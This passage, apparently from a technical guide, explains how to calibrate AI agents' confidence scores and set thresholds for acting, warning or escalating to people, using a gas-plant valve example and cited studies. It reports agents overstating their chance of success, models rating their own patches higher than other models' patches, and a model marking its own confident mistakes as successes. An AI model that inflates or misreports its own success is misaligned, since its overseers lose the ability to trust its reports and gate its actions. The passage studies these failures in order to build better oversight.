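Here zᵢ is the raw output for option i. The designer chooses the temperature T that maximises the probability of the outcomes in a calibration set, which consists of labelled past cases kept out of training. When there are only two options, such as leak and no leak, the formula divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67.

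Temperature scaling cannot improve how well a two-option score ranks cases, because it leaves their order unchanged. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on the TruthfulQA question set from 0.386 to 0.154, while the AUROC stayed at 0.794.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so it also cannot move a score across 0.5. This matters when a model is badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A fresh instance of the same model then inspected each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches were correct, and temperature scaling cannot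 lower a score of 0.73 below 0.5.

Platt scaling fits an offset to the log-odds as well as a factor, and it reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The paper does not mention fitting it on separate tasks from those used to measure the ECE, so the error on new tasks may be higher. The AUROC was also only 0.58. Calibrated scores that rank this poorly have to cluster around the average success rate of 35%, so a threshold of 0.80 would authorise almost no actions.

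### Five sources of a score

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, not whether the action is right. "Close valve 3" and "shut the feed valve" may mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them. The combined probability also falls as the output gets longer, so the score may partly measure length. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

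Training can reverse this signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict its success in three simulated text environments. Before training, the model's confidence in its wording predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three. After training, the AUROC for confidence in wording was 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, so the model tended to be surer of its wording on steps from failed runs. A governor using this score would have started favouring the wrong actions after a model update, with no change to its own code.

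**Stated confidence.** The designer can ask the model how likely it is to be right. This takes little compute and works for any kind of output, but the answers tend to be too high. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% against a true success rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%. Inspecting the finished patch did not help the models tell good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 when they saw the patch and 0.53 to 0.64 when they saw only the task, although 100 tasks are too few to establish that the difference is real.

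Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount, so rescaling the original estimates would have calibrated them better. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered the estimates for incorrect patches more. If that difference holds on a larger sample, the prompt also helps rank correct patches above incorrect ones.

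The tools an agent uses also affect its stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools, on questions that every version got wrong. On one set of factual questions, training the model to use web search raised its average confidence in these wrong answers from 0.879 to 0.948. On competition mathematics from 2024, training it to run code lowered its average confidence from 0.968 to 0.868. Confidence remained far too high with both tools, but the changes were in opposite directions, so one correction is unlikely to suit both.

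A correction also may not carry over between related models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.344 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An operator who switched to the cheaper model would need to recalibrate the governor.

The system can estimate confidence by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often it gets the same answer. This measures consistency, so it misleads when the model makes the same mistake every time, as it would if all ten samples relied on the same faulty gas detector. Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before any work began, all three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

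Repeated sampling works best for short answers that software can compare. It works less well for code, because two correct solutions may have almost no lines in common, and it is impractical for long agent runs. At the plant, repeated sampling is possible for the model's diagnosis but not for the valve closure, because the governor cannot close the valve ten times to compare the outcomes.

**A separate verifier**, either a second model or a second call to the same one, can judge the proposal. Its score reflects how convincing the proposal looks, so it misleads when a failed run looks like a successful one. Models may also favour their own work. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's. A verifier can also be trained on labelled runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this using features of the whole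 run, such as how the model's confidence changes from step to step. A verifier is most valuable when it has evidence that the proposing model lacked, such as a test result or a reading from a second gas detector.

**Past success on similar cases.** The last source is the system's own record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes XConf, a method that finds the 50 past cases most similar to the new one in both task and stated confidence, and calculates how many succeeded. It then shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two figures. If a model states 0.9 on a kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, the record lowers the score.

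Zhang and colleagues compared four of these approaches on AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each cell gives the AUROC first, then the ECE:

| Model | Stated confidence | Same model re-reads the run | Trained verifier | Past success (XConf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.750 / 0.396 | 0.811 / 0.392 | 0.733 / 0.285 | 0.827 / 0.098 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.834 / 0.077 | 0.778 / 0.089 | 0.900 / 0.225 | 0.911 / 0.077 |
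| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.583 / 0.397 | 0.665 / 0.368 | 0.636 / 0.029 | 0.837 / 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.703 / 0.164 | 0.631 / 0.119 | 0.611 / 0.222 | 0.882 / 0.087 |

A confidence score can be well calibrated but rank poorly, or the reverse. The trained verifier was very well calibrated for Qwen3.5 but ranked poorly, while for Gemini 3.5 Flash it ranked well but was badly calibrated. XConf had the best AUROC for all four models. When Gemini 3.5 Flash declined the tenth of tasks with the lowest XConf scores, it succeeded on 89.2% of the rest, compared with 80.5% of all tasks.

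The comparison gives XConf an advantage because its past cases came from the same benchmark as the new ones, so they probably resembled the new cases more closely than a working system's would. The method also needs outcomes from an independent source. When the model graded its own past cases, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the model wrongly marked its confident mistakes as successes. Using another model's record lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on most of the datasets tested.

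A record of 50 cases also cannot justify a gate at 0.99. Even if all 50 succeeded, the true success rate could still be 94%, since a system with that rate would produce 50 successes in a row about 5% of the time. Real leaks are rare, so the plant may take years to collect even 50 close matches.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A score of 0.50 at the plant can have two causes. The readings may fit a small leak and a planned release of gas equally well. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and further training would not reduce it. Alternatively, the training data may not include the current wind direction, which is a case of epistemic uncertainty that more data would reduce.

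One way to separate them is to train several models and see whether they agree. If two models both give a leak a probability of 0.50, the case itself looks ambiguous. If one gives 0.98 and the other 0.02, the average is still 0.50, but at least one of them is badly wrong. Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I

Here p is each model's probability, H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) and I measures disagreement between the models. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both examples. When the models all output 0.50, all of it is ambiguity and I is 0. When they output 0.98 and 0.02, 0.14 bits are ambiguity and 0.86 are disagreement.

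Ambiguity and lack of knowledge call for different responses. If the readings are ambiguous, the governor should ask the operator whether anyone planned to release gas. If the model lacks knowledge, the system should get more evidence or hand the decision over. Most deployed language models are single models with no others to compare against, so this calculation would count all of their uncertainty as ambiguity, even when they lack knowledge. Researchers have devised approximations, but a designer should not expect to learn from a single score which response is needed.

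### Scores over many steps

An agent that takes 30 steps can have a score for each step or a score for the whole task, and it isn't safe to calculate one from the other. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps that both succeed if a coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. The example assumes that a failed step ruins the task. When an agent can retry steps, the link between step scores and task success is even weaker.

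Hathidara therefore trained the model to predict whether the whole attempt would succeed. On recorded runs, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. With training on live runs in ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But a simple predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 on the recorded runs, beating the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Some of the gain therefore came from tracking how far the run had got, but not all of it, because the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length.

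Lin and colleagues found much the same with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, where stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 instead became underconfident. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, against a true success rate of 27%. The estimate fell for successful and failed attempts alike, so a governor triggered by the fall would have interrupted both. A multi-step agent therefore needs its calibration checked at the point in the run where the governor will use the score.

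### REFLEX with Jev: useful without being calibrated

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes an agent whose routine decisions come from Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of options and attaches a confidence score. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the choice. Otherwise, the step goes to a large language model, which is stronger than Jev, and not to a person.

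The agent was tested on 100 tasks in a simulated environment, ranging from single actions to ambiguous requests and actions governed by a policy. A task counted as a success if it ended in the right state without breaking the policy.

| Threshold | Coverage | Invalid share of executed decisions | Large-model calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.691 | 0.40% | 1.12 | 95% |
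| 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.45% | 1.30 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.514 | 0.49% | 1.93 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 0.468 | 0% | 2.18 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 0.439 | 0% | 2.30 | 88% |

At a threshold of 0.50, 250 of the 251 decisions that Jev made alone were valid, and the exception was harmless and recoverable. Raising the threshold to 0.95 avoided that error, but coverage fell from 0.691 to 0.439 and the number of calls to the large model doubled. The share of tasks completed fell to 88%, the same as for the large model alone. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the large model's result changed by three points when Wu and Lim repeated the test.

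Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129, so its scores were not accurate probabilities. They were still useful for ranking decisions. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.019, compared with 0.145 if the agent had escalated at random. Jev seems to have been underconfident about the decisions it executed. Roughly a third of those accepted at 0.50 would have failed a threshold of 0.95, yet nearly all were valid. An owner who read the scores as probabilities and required 0.95 would have lost that coverage while preventing very few errors.

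Wu and Lim's other tests were less favourable. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, Jev chose the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions, but it was right in only 52 of 100 cases when deciding whether to call any function at all. Its incorrect calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.70 would have let some of them through. This is a serious weakness for a governor, which mainly has to decide whether to act.

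In another test, on 60 customer-service-style tasks, a cheap language model that decided for itself when to escalate completed 92% and cost less than the agent with Jev, which completed 85%. The difference in success could be due to chance, but a numerical confidence score gave no clear advantage in this test. All of these results come from one proprietary decision model, so they are weak evidence about other models.

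### Checks before setting a threshold

The designer should compare scores with outcomes near the intended threshold, as well as across all cases above it. Suppose that 1,000 past cases score above 0.80. Of the 900 that score above 0.90, 1% are wrong, but of the 100 between 0.80 and 0.90, 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, which may look acceptable despite the high error rate near the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would remove 30 of the 39 errors and reduce coverage by only a tenth. The check needs enough cases near the threshold, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 80 of 100 independent cases prove warranted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

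**Each action class needs its own check.** Pooled results can hide a class in which the score is worthless. Wu and Lim ran a controlled experiment with 1,440 decisions of six types, and Jev got 85.6% right overall. It made no mistakes on retrieving information, choosing ordinary tools or following workflows, but it was right 51% of the time when deciding whether an action was too risky to take without authority. At the plant, good results for closing the valve don't show that the score is reliable for reopening it. If a class has too few past cases to check, its actions should stay in the warn tier until it has more.

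A random split of past data doesn't test the score on unfamiliar inputs, because the test cases resemble those it learned from. The designer should instead set aside whole groups, such as one detector, season or site, and check whether the score is still calibrated on them. The score may also become miscalibrated when the model is updated. Cherifi's charging-station design retrains its models every week, so a calibration temperature fitted only once could soon be out of date. Even with the same model, the score can become miscalibrated if leaks become rarer or more common.

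The designer should also deliberately feed the system bad data, for example by freezing one detector at its last reading or swapping the signals from two others. Under Or's definition, an authorised action is a silent failure if the evidence behind it was inadequate, even when the action turns out to be right. A system that closes the valve on a frozen reading has therefore failed the test whether or not there is a leak. If the confidence score stays high while the reading is frozen, the plant needs a hard condition that detects frozen readings.

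## Setting thresholds from the costs of error

A well-calibrated score does not determine the thresholds. A leak probability of 0.4 may justify closing the gas valve if a wrong closure does little harm, but even 0.99 may not be enough if a wrong closure would be disastrous. One way to set the thresholds is to assign a cost to each outcome and choose, at every score, the tier with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this method for classifiers. The costs need not be money, and Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

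### Acting or asking

Suppose the governor can either execute an action or pass it to a person. Asking costs c, in the person's time and the delay. A wrong action costs w, which is more than c, and a right action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the action is right, executing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, while asking costs c whatever p is. Executing costs no more than asking when

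(1 − p)w ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c/w.

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so the owner can decide how many unnecessary questions they would accept to avoid one wrong action, without putting a separate value on either. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.90 is treating a wrong action as ten times as bad as asking, whether or not anyone considered the ratio.

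DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with calibrated scores, 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. A lower threshold lets through cases where the expected cost of error, (1 − p)w, is greater than the cost of human review, c, and a higher one sends people cases where it is smaller. The threshold is unique only if some cases score close to it. If no proposal scores between 0.70 and 0.80, for example, every threshold in that gap produces the same decisions.

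Their other theorem shows that when scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, the expected cost grows with the size of the bias. Overconfidence of 0.05 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.05, which does far more damage at higher cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, the governor then executes some actions that are only 70% likely to be right, at an expected cost of 1.2 questions each instead of 1. At a ratio of 100, it executes some that are 94% likely to be right, at an expected cost of six questions each.

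When there is nobody to ask, the alternative to acting is to hold back, which also has a cost if the action was needed. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use the formula for that case:

p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%, even if the student will probably stay. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, the default in the software library scikit-learn. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is most likely not optimal.

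### Three tiers at the plant

The gas valve needs two thresholds because the governor can log, warn or close. Suppose a leak nobody deals with costs 1,000 units, a false closure costs 100, and a warning costs 5 in operator attention. The operator catches 80% of the leaks they are warned about, so a real leak still costs 200 on average after a warning. If p is the probability of a real leak, the expected costs are as follows.

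| Probability of a leak | Log: 1000p | Warn: 5 + 200p | Close: 100(1 − p) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.2 | 99.9 | Log |
| 0.05 | 50 | 15 | 95 | Warn |
| 0.30 | 300 | 65 | 70 | Warn |
| 0.40 | 400 | 85 | 60 | Close |
| 0.86 | 860 | 177 | 14 | Close |

Each cost is a straight line in p, and the thresholds lie where the lowest line changes:

- Logging and warning cost the same when 1000p = 5 + 200p, so p = 5/800 = 0.00625.
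- Warning and closing cost the same when 5 + 200p = 100(1 − p), so p = 95/300, or about 0.317.

Both thresholds are far below the illustrative 0.30 and 0.80 used earlier for this plant. With a missed leak still costing 1,000 units, the earlier thresholds would be right only if a warning cost 240 and a false closure 2,000. They therefore imply that a false closure is twice as bad as a missed leak, which few owners would say.

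Thresholds that lower the total cost of errors can raise the share of executed actions that are wrong. In the ten past cases used earlier, lowering the threshold for closing the valve from 0.80 to 0.317 cuts the total cost from 525 to 305, counting 205 for each real leak that only triggers a warning. But the executed error rate rises from 20% to 33%, because three of the nine closures are now false. If the owner also limits wrong closures, that limit may conflict with the lower-cost threshold.

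The result depends heavily on the cost of a false closure. If a false closure costs 100,000 because the line feeds a process that takes weeks to restart, the second threshold rises to about 0.998. The first stays at 0.00625, because the choice between logging and warning doesn't involve closing. At a score of 0.86, closing would have an expected cost of 14,000, compared with 177 for a warning.

A tier can also drop out. Without warnings, the governor would switch from logging to closing at p = 1/11, or about 0.091, where each has an expected cost of 90.9. A warning's expected cost there is 18.2 plus the cost of the operator's attention. If that attention costs more than about 73, a warning is never the cheapest option and the tier should be removed. Elkan's quick test for useless options, which drops any option that costs at least as much as some other option in every possible state, would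 not catch this. A warning that costs 80 in attention is cheaper than logging if there is a leak and cheaper than closing if there isn't, but at every probability either logging or closing has a lower expected cost. The designer therefore has to compare the expected costs of all the options across the range of probabilities.

### The person's own error rate

The two-option formula assumes that the person asked is always right, whereas the plant calculation allows for an operator who misses one leak in five. If the operator caught only 40% of leaks, the warning line would be 5 + 600p and the thresholds would be 0.0125 and about 0.136. The warning band would shrink from both ends, and the system would close the valve itself in many cases that it now leaves to the operator.

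*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a robot that has failed at a task should try a repair and when it should ask someone what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 and a question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting on it has an expected cost of 11 − 10p and asking has an expected cost of 6 − 1.5p, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. If the person were always right, the threshold would be 0.70, which matches 1 − c/w when the question costs c = 3 and a mistake adds w = 10.

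The threshold falls sharply as the penalty for asking a question rises. It is 0.82 for a penalty of 1, 0.59 for 3 and 0.24 for 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

### Counting every cost from the same point

Many mistakes in cost tables come from measuring the entries against different baselines. In the plant example, closing the valve on a real leak is assigned zero cost, although it stops production just as a false closure does. Leaving out that loss is defensible, because a real leak would force a shutdown anyway. If an engineer counts it by changing the cost of closing to a flat 100, the warning line must also rise from 5 + 200p to 5 + 280p, because the operator also stops production after catching a leak. Making both changes moves the closing threshold only from 0.317 to 0.339, but forgetting the second moves it to 0.475.

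Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a cost table published with a well-known German credit dataset. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after refusing either. The lending threshold happens to be 5/6 with or without the mistake, but any total calculated from the table is wrong. Elkan recommends recording benefits instead of costs, all measured from the position before the decision.

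The phrase "an error costs four times as much" gives different thresholds depending on what the error is compared with. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 0.75. But many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty λ for a wrong one, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 then gives 0.80, and a penalty of 3 gives 0.75. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold t in the instructions of such tests and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t).

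Costs can also vary within one class of action. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and costs $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, a $100 payment if it is about 85% likely or more, and a $1,000 payment if it is about 96% likely or more. A governor can calculate a threshold for each payment from these costs and gains, or group payments by size and set one threshold per group.

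### When wrong actions differ in cost

A robot that misunderstands which bolt to fetch wastes a minute, while one that obeys a dangerous instruction may injure someone. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, therefore gives four probabilities to each instruction that a robot receives: that it is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it, and the operator's cost table sets the boundaries:

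| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, asking instead of executing saves 18 when it is unsafe and costs 1 when it is clear. The robot should therefore execute only if the instruction is more than 18/19, or about 95%, likely to be clear. If it must be either clear or ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6. With all four possibilities open, the robot executes when asking would cost more than executing and refusing is no cheaper, which for this table comes to

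P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

Two instructions can both be 90% likely to be clear and still need different treatment. The right-hand side is 0.5 if the other 10% is all ambiguity, so the robot executes, but 1.8 if it is all danger, so the robot asks. A single score for "the action is warranted" does not distinguish these cases, so a designer with only one score has to either set the threshold for the worst plausible kind of error or rule out that kind with a hard condition.

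Derner's cost for asking about an unsafe instruction also shows that an escalation cost should include the risk that the person insists and the robot obeys. One of the 2 units covers the question, and the other covers this risk, which has an expected cost of 1 unit if it happens one time in 20 and costs 20 units.

The gate executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, though with a sample of that size the true rate of unsafe execution could still be about 2%. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an agent with no gate. The systems only made decisions about written instructions, and no robot moved. Derner scored every system with the same cost table that the gate used to decide. After seeing test results, Derner also defined the family of candidate gates and the rule for choosing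 among them.

A threshold near 0.95 is useful only if the score can take several values near 0.95. A simpler version of the gate estimated the probabilities from ten sampled answers, which were often unanimous. Ten identical answers always give the same probability, and whether it passes the threshold depends on a smoothing constant. In two of the six model set-ups it did not pass, so the gate never executed a clear instruction.

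### Leaving the calculation to the model

An owner who knows the costs of error could put them in the prompt and let the model decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well this works on the same recorded decisions they used to measure implicit thresholds. Those decisions cover hotel bookings, loan applications, abusive Wikipedia comments and films.

By the cost formula, GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53% implies that an error is about twice as bad as a question. Qwen3.5-397B's 81% implies that it is about 5 times as bad, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92% about 12 times.

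The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompts and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

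Next, they restored the accuracy figure and told two models that an error cost four times as much as escalating. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the correct threshold of 0.75.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

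Stating the costs barely improved Qwen3.5-9B's decisions until it could also reason at length. Even in the best result, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although the calculation takes one line of code. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy figure in the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film data, which was not in its training set. But the training had not given it a way to estimate its own accuracy. When the prompt omitted the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its success rate on the hotel and loan data fell to about 84%.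 At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

Other experiments also found that models respond poorly to stated costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly ever declined more often. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often the models asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did find that confidence predicted when four models abstained, but a model can abstain more when it is less confident and still fail to move its threshold when the costs change.

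Wang and colleagues also applied the cost formula outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Every average was still below zero, the score for never answering, because the formula, though correct, relied on confidence figures that were too high.

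Training may eventually make models follow stated targets more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one such method and notes that an earlier one failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with the same aim but warns that an incentive does not ensure that a model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. For now, the governor should do the calculation itself, so that the owner can change a cost without retraining anything and an auditor can check the result.

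### Estimating the costs

People find it easier to say which of several outcomes is worst than to say how many times worse one is than another. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to estimate the harm from wrong answers to 15,000 questions. Language models saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model then turned these choices into a harm score for each question. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on 25 people's choices, so the models' judgements are a reasonable first draft but can't replace the owner's.

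Comparisons alone are also not enough to set a threshold. They can show that reopening the valve is riskier than closing it, but the formula requires a figure for how much riskier. To set the scale, the owner has to assign numerical values directly to at least a few of the outcomes.

The owner will usually know each cost only as a range. Suppose a false closure at the plant costs between 50 and 200, and a missed leak between 500 and 2,000. The closing threshold is then 0.10 if a false closure costs 50 and a missed leak 2,000, but 0.65 if they cost 200 and 500. Seven of the ten past cases scored above 0.65, so closing the valve was the lowest-cost choice for them throughout the range. The owner needs better cost estimates only for the other three. Derner runs a similar check with ten alternative cost tables. The check needs no new model outputs because changing the costs doesn't change the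 probabilities.

If the owner wants a single number for an uncertain cost, it should be the average, not the typical value. Suppose a false closure costs 100 nine times out of ten and 100,000 otherwise. The typical cost of 100 gives a closing threshold of 0.317, while the average cost of 10,090 gives 0.98. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) shows how to put a confidence interval around a threshold calculated from an average failure cost. The interval reflects limited data on past failures, not disagreement about how much a failure matters.

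A governor can keep any action class without agreed error costs out of the act tier. Yamin and colleagues applied the same rule when they left one of the two error costs out of a problem. They counted a response as correct only if it named the missing cost and made no decision.

### Objections to pricing harm

Some people object that certain harms have no price. They argue that no number of avoided shutdowns makes up for a death, and that it is already a moral mistake to put both on one scale. The usual reply is that every threshold implies a price, so refusing to state one only hides it. This reply is right about the arithmetic and gives owners a good reason to work out what their existing thresholds imply, but it does not show that the trade is acceptable. An owner who learns that a threshold implies a low price for a worker's life may reasonably conclude that the action should never depend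 on a score. Derner describes the cost table as stating "a preference rather than an estimate", and owners are entitled to prefer to leave some outcomes out of it. They can bar the action whatever the score or, as *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes, set a tolerated error rate and automate as much as that rate allows.

The owner chooses the costs, but other people may suffer the harm. The plant's figure of 1,000 for a missed leak might cover lost gas and repairs but leave out the people who live next door. If the harm to them is worth another 9,000, including it lowers the warning threshold from 0.00625 to about 0.0006 and the closing threshold from 0.317 to about 0.045. Leaving it out would make the system wait for far stronger evidence before protecting them. Including it only partly corrects the problem, because a large enough saving for the owner could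 still outweigh a risk to people who never agreed to it. A separate limit on that risk, set with the people who face it or by a regulator, would protect them regardless of how much the owner could save.

The method is weakest for very rare catastrophes. Suppose a false closure can rupture a pipe upstream, at a cost of 10 million. If one false closure in 100,000 does so, the average cost of a false closure rises by 100 and the closing threshold rises from 0.317 to about 0.49. A rate of one in 10,000 gives a threshold of 0.84, and one in 1,000 gives 0.98. No plant has enough false closures on record to tell these rates apart, so the threshold depends on a guess about the rate. Minimising average cost is also the wrong aim for an owner who could not survive a single rupture.

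A hard condition works better here. The plant could forbid automatic closure whenever the upstream pressure is high enough to rupture the pipe, and set the threshold from the costs of error the rest of the time. If no such condition exists, the calculation can still show that the action does not belong in the act tier. A threshold of 0.998 is worth using only if the owner can check that actions above it are wrong no more than twice in 1,000. That would take about 1,500 past cases without an error. Until the plant has them, the valve should close only when the operator agrees.

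## Setting thresholds from a permitted error rate and test data

An owner who cannot estimate the cost of a wrong shutdown may still know how many wrong shutdowns would be too many. The owner can set a threshold from that limit and a set of past cases with known outcomes, even if the scores are not calibrated.

### From a budget to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. The owner fixes an error budget, such as 1%, and specifies what it is a percentage of.
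2. Technicians establish the outcome of every proposal in a calibration set.
3. For each candidate threshold, an engineer counts the wrong actions that the governor would have executed.
4. The engineer adds a margin for the size of the sample.
5. The governor gets the most permissive threshold that still meets the budget, since that one gives the highest coverage.

A plant can easily get the second step wrong by investigating only the alarms on which the valve closed. It then has no outcomes for the proposals that scored lower, so it cannot tell what a lower threshold would have done. Technicians also have to check the proposals that the governor held back.

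The margin in the fourth step matters because small samples often understate the error rate. If the true error rate among executed closures is 1.5%, a sample of 200 will contain two errors or fewer about 42% of the time, and the plant will appear to meet a permitted error rate of 1%. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they calculate the margin and what they guarantee.

### Conformal risk control and CORA

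*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score s from 0 to 1. A high score means harm is likely, so the scale is the reverse of a confidence score. The agent executes the action if s is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends aborting, reconsidering or asking the user to confirm.

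The threshold comes from a method called conformal risk control. For each of the n actions in the calibration set, let Lᵢ(τ) equal 1 if the action is harmful and the agent would have executed it at threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. With an error budget of α, the rule is

τ̂ = the largest τ for which (L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator is the margin. It counts the next action, whose outcome is still unknown, as harmful and executed. With 999 past cases and a 1% budget, the numerator can be at most 10, so the rule allows nine harmful executed actions. No threshold can meet a budget below 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 cases none passes at 1%, even if no case was harmful.

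The rule guarantees that the probability of the next proposed action being both harmful and executed is at most α. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the engineer knew the next case's outcome too, and chose the largest threshold τ* at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The real threshold τ̂ can't be larger than τ*, because the rule already assumes the worst about the next case. A smaller threshold never executes more actions, so the loss on the next case is no greater at τ̂ than at τ*.
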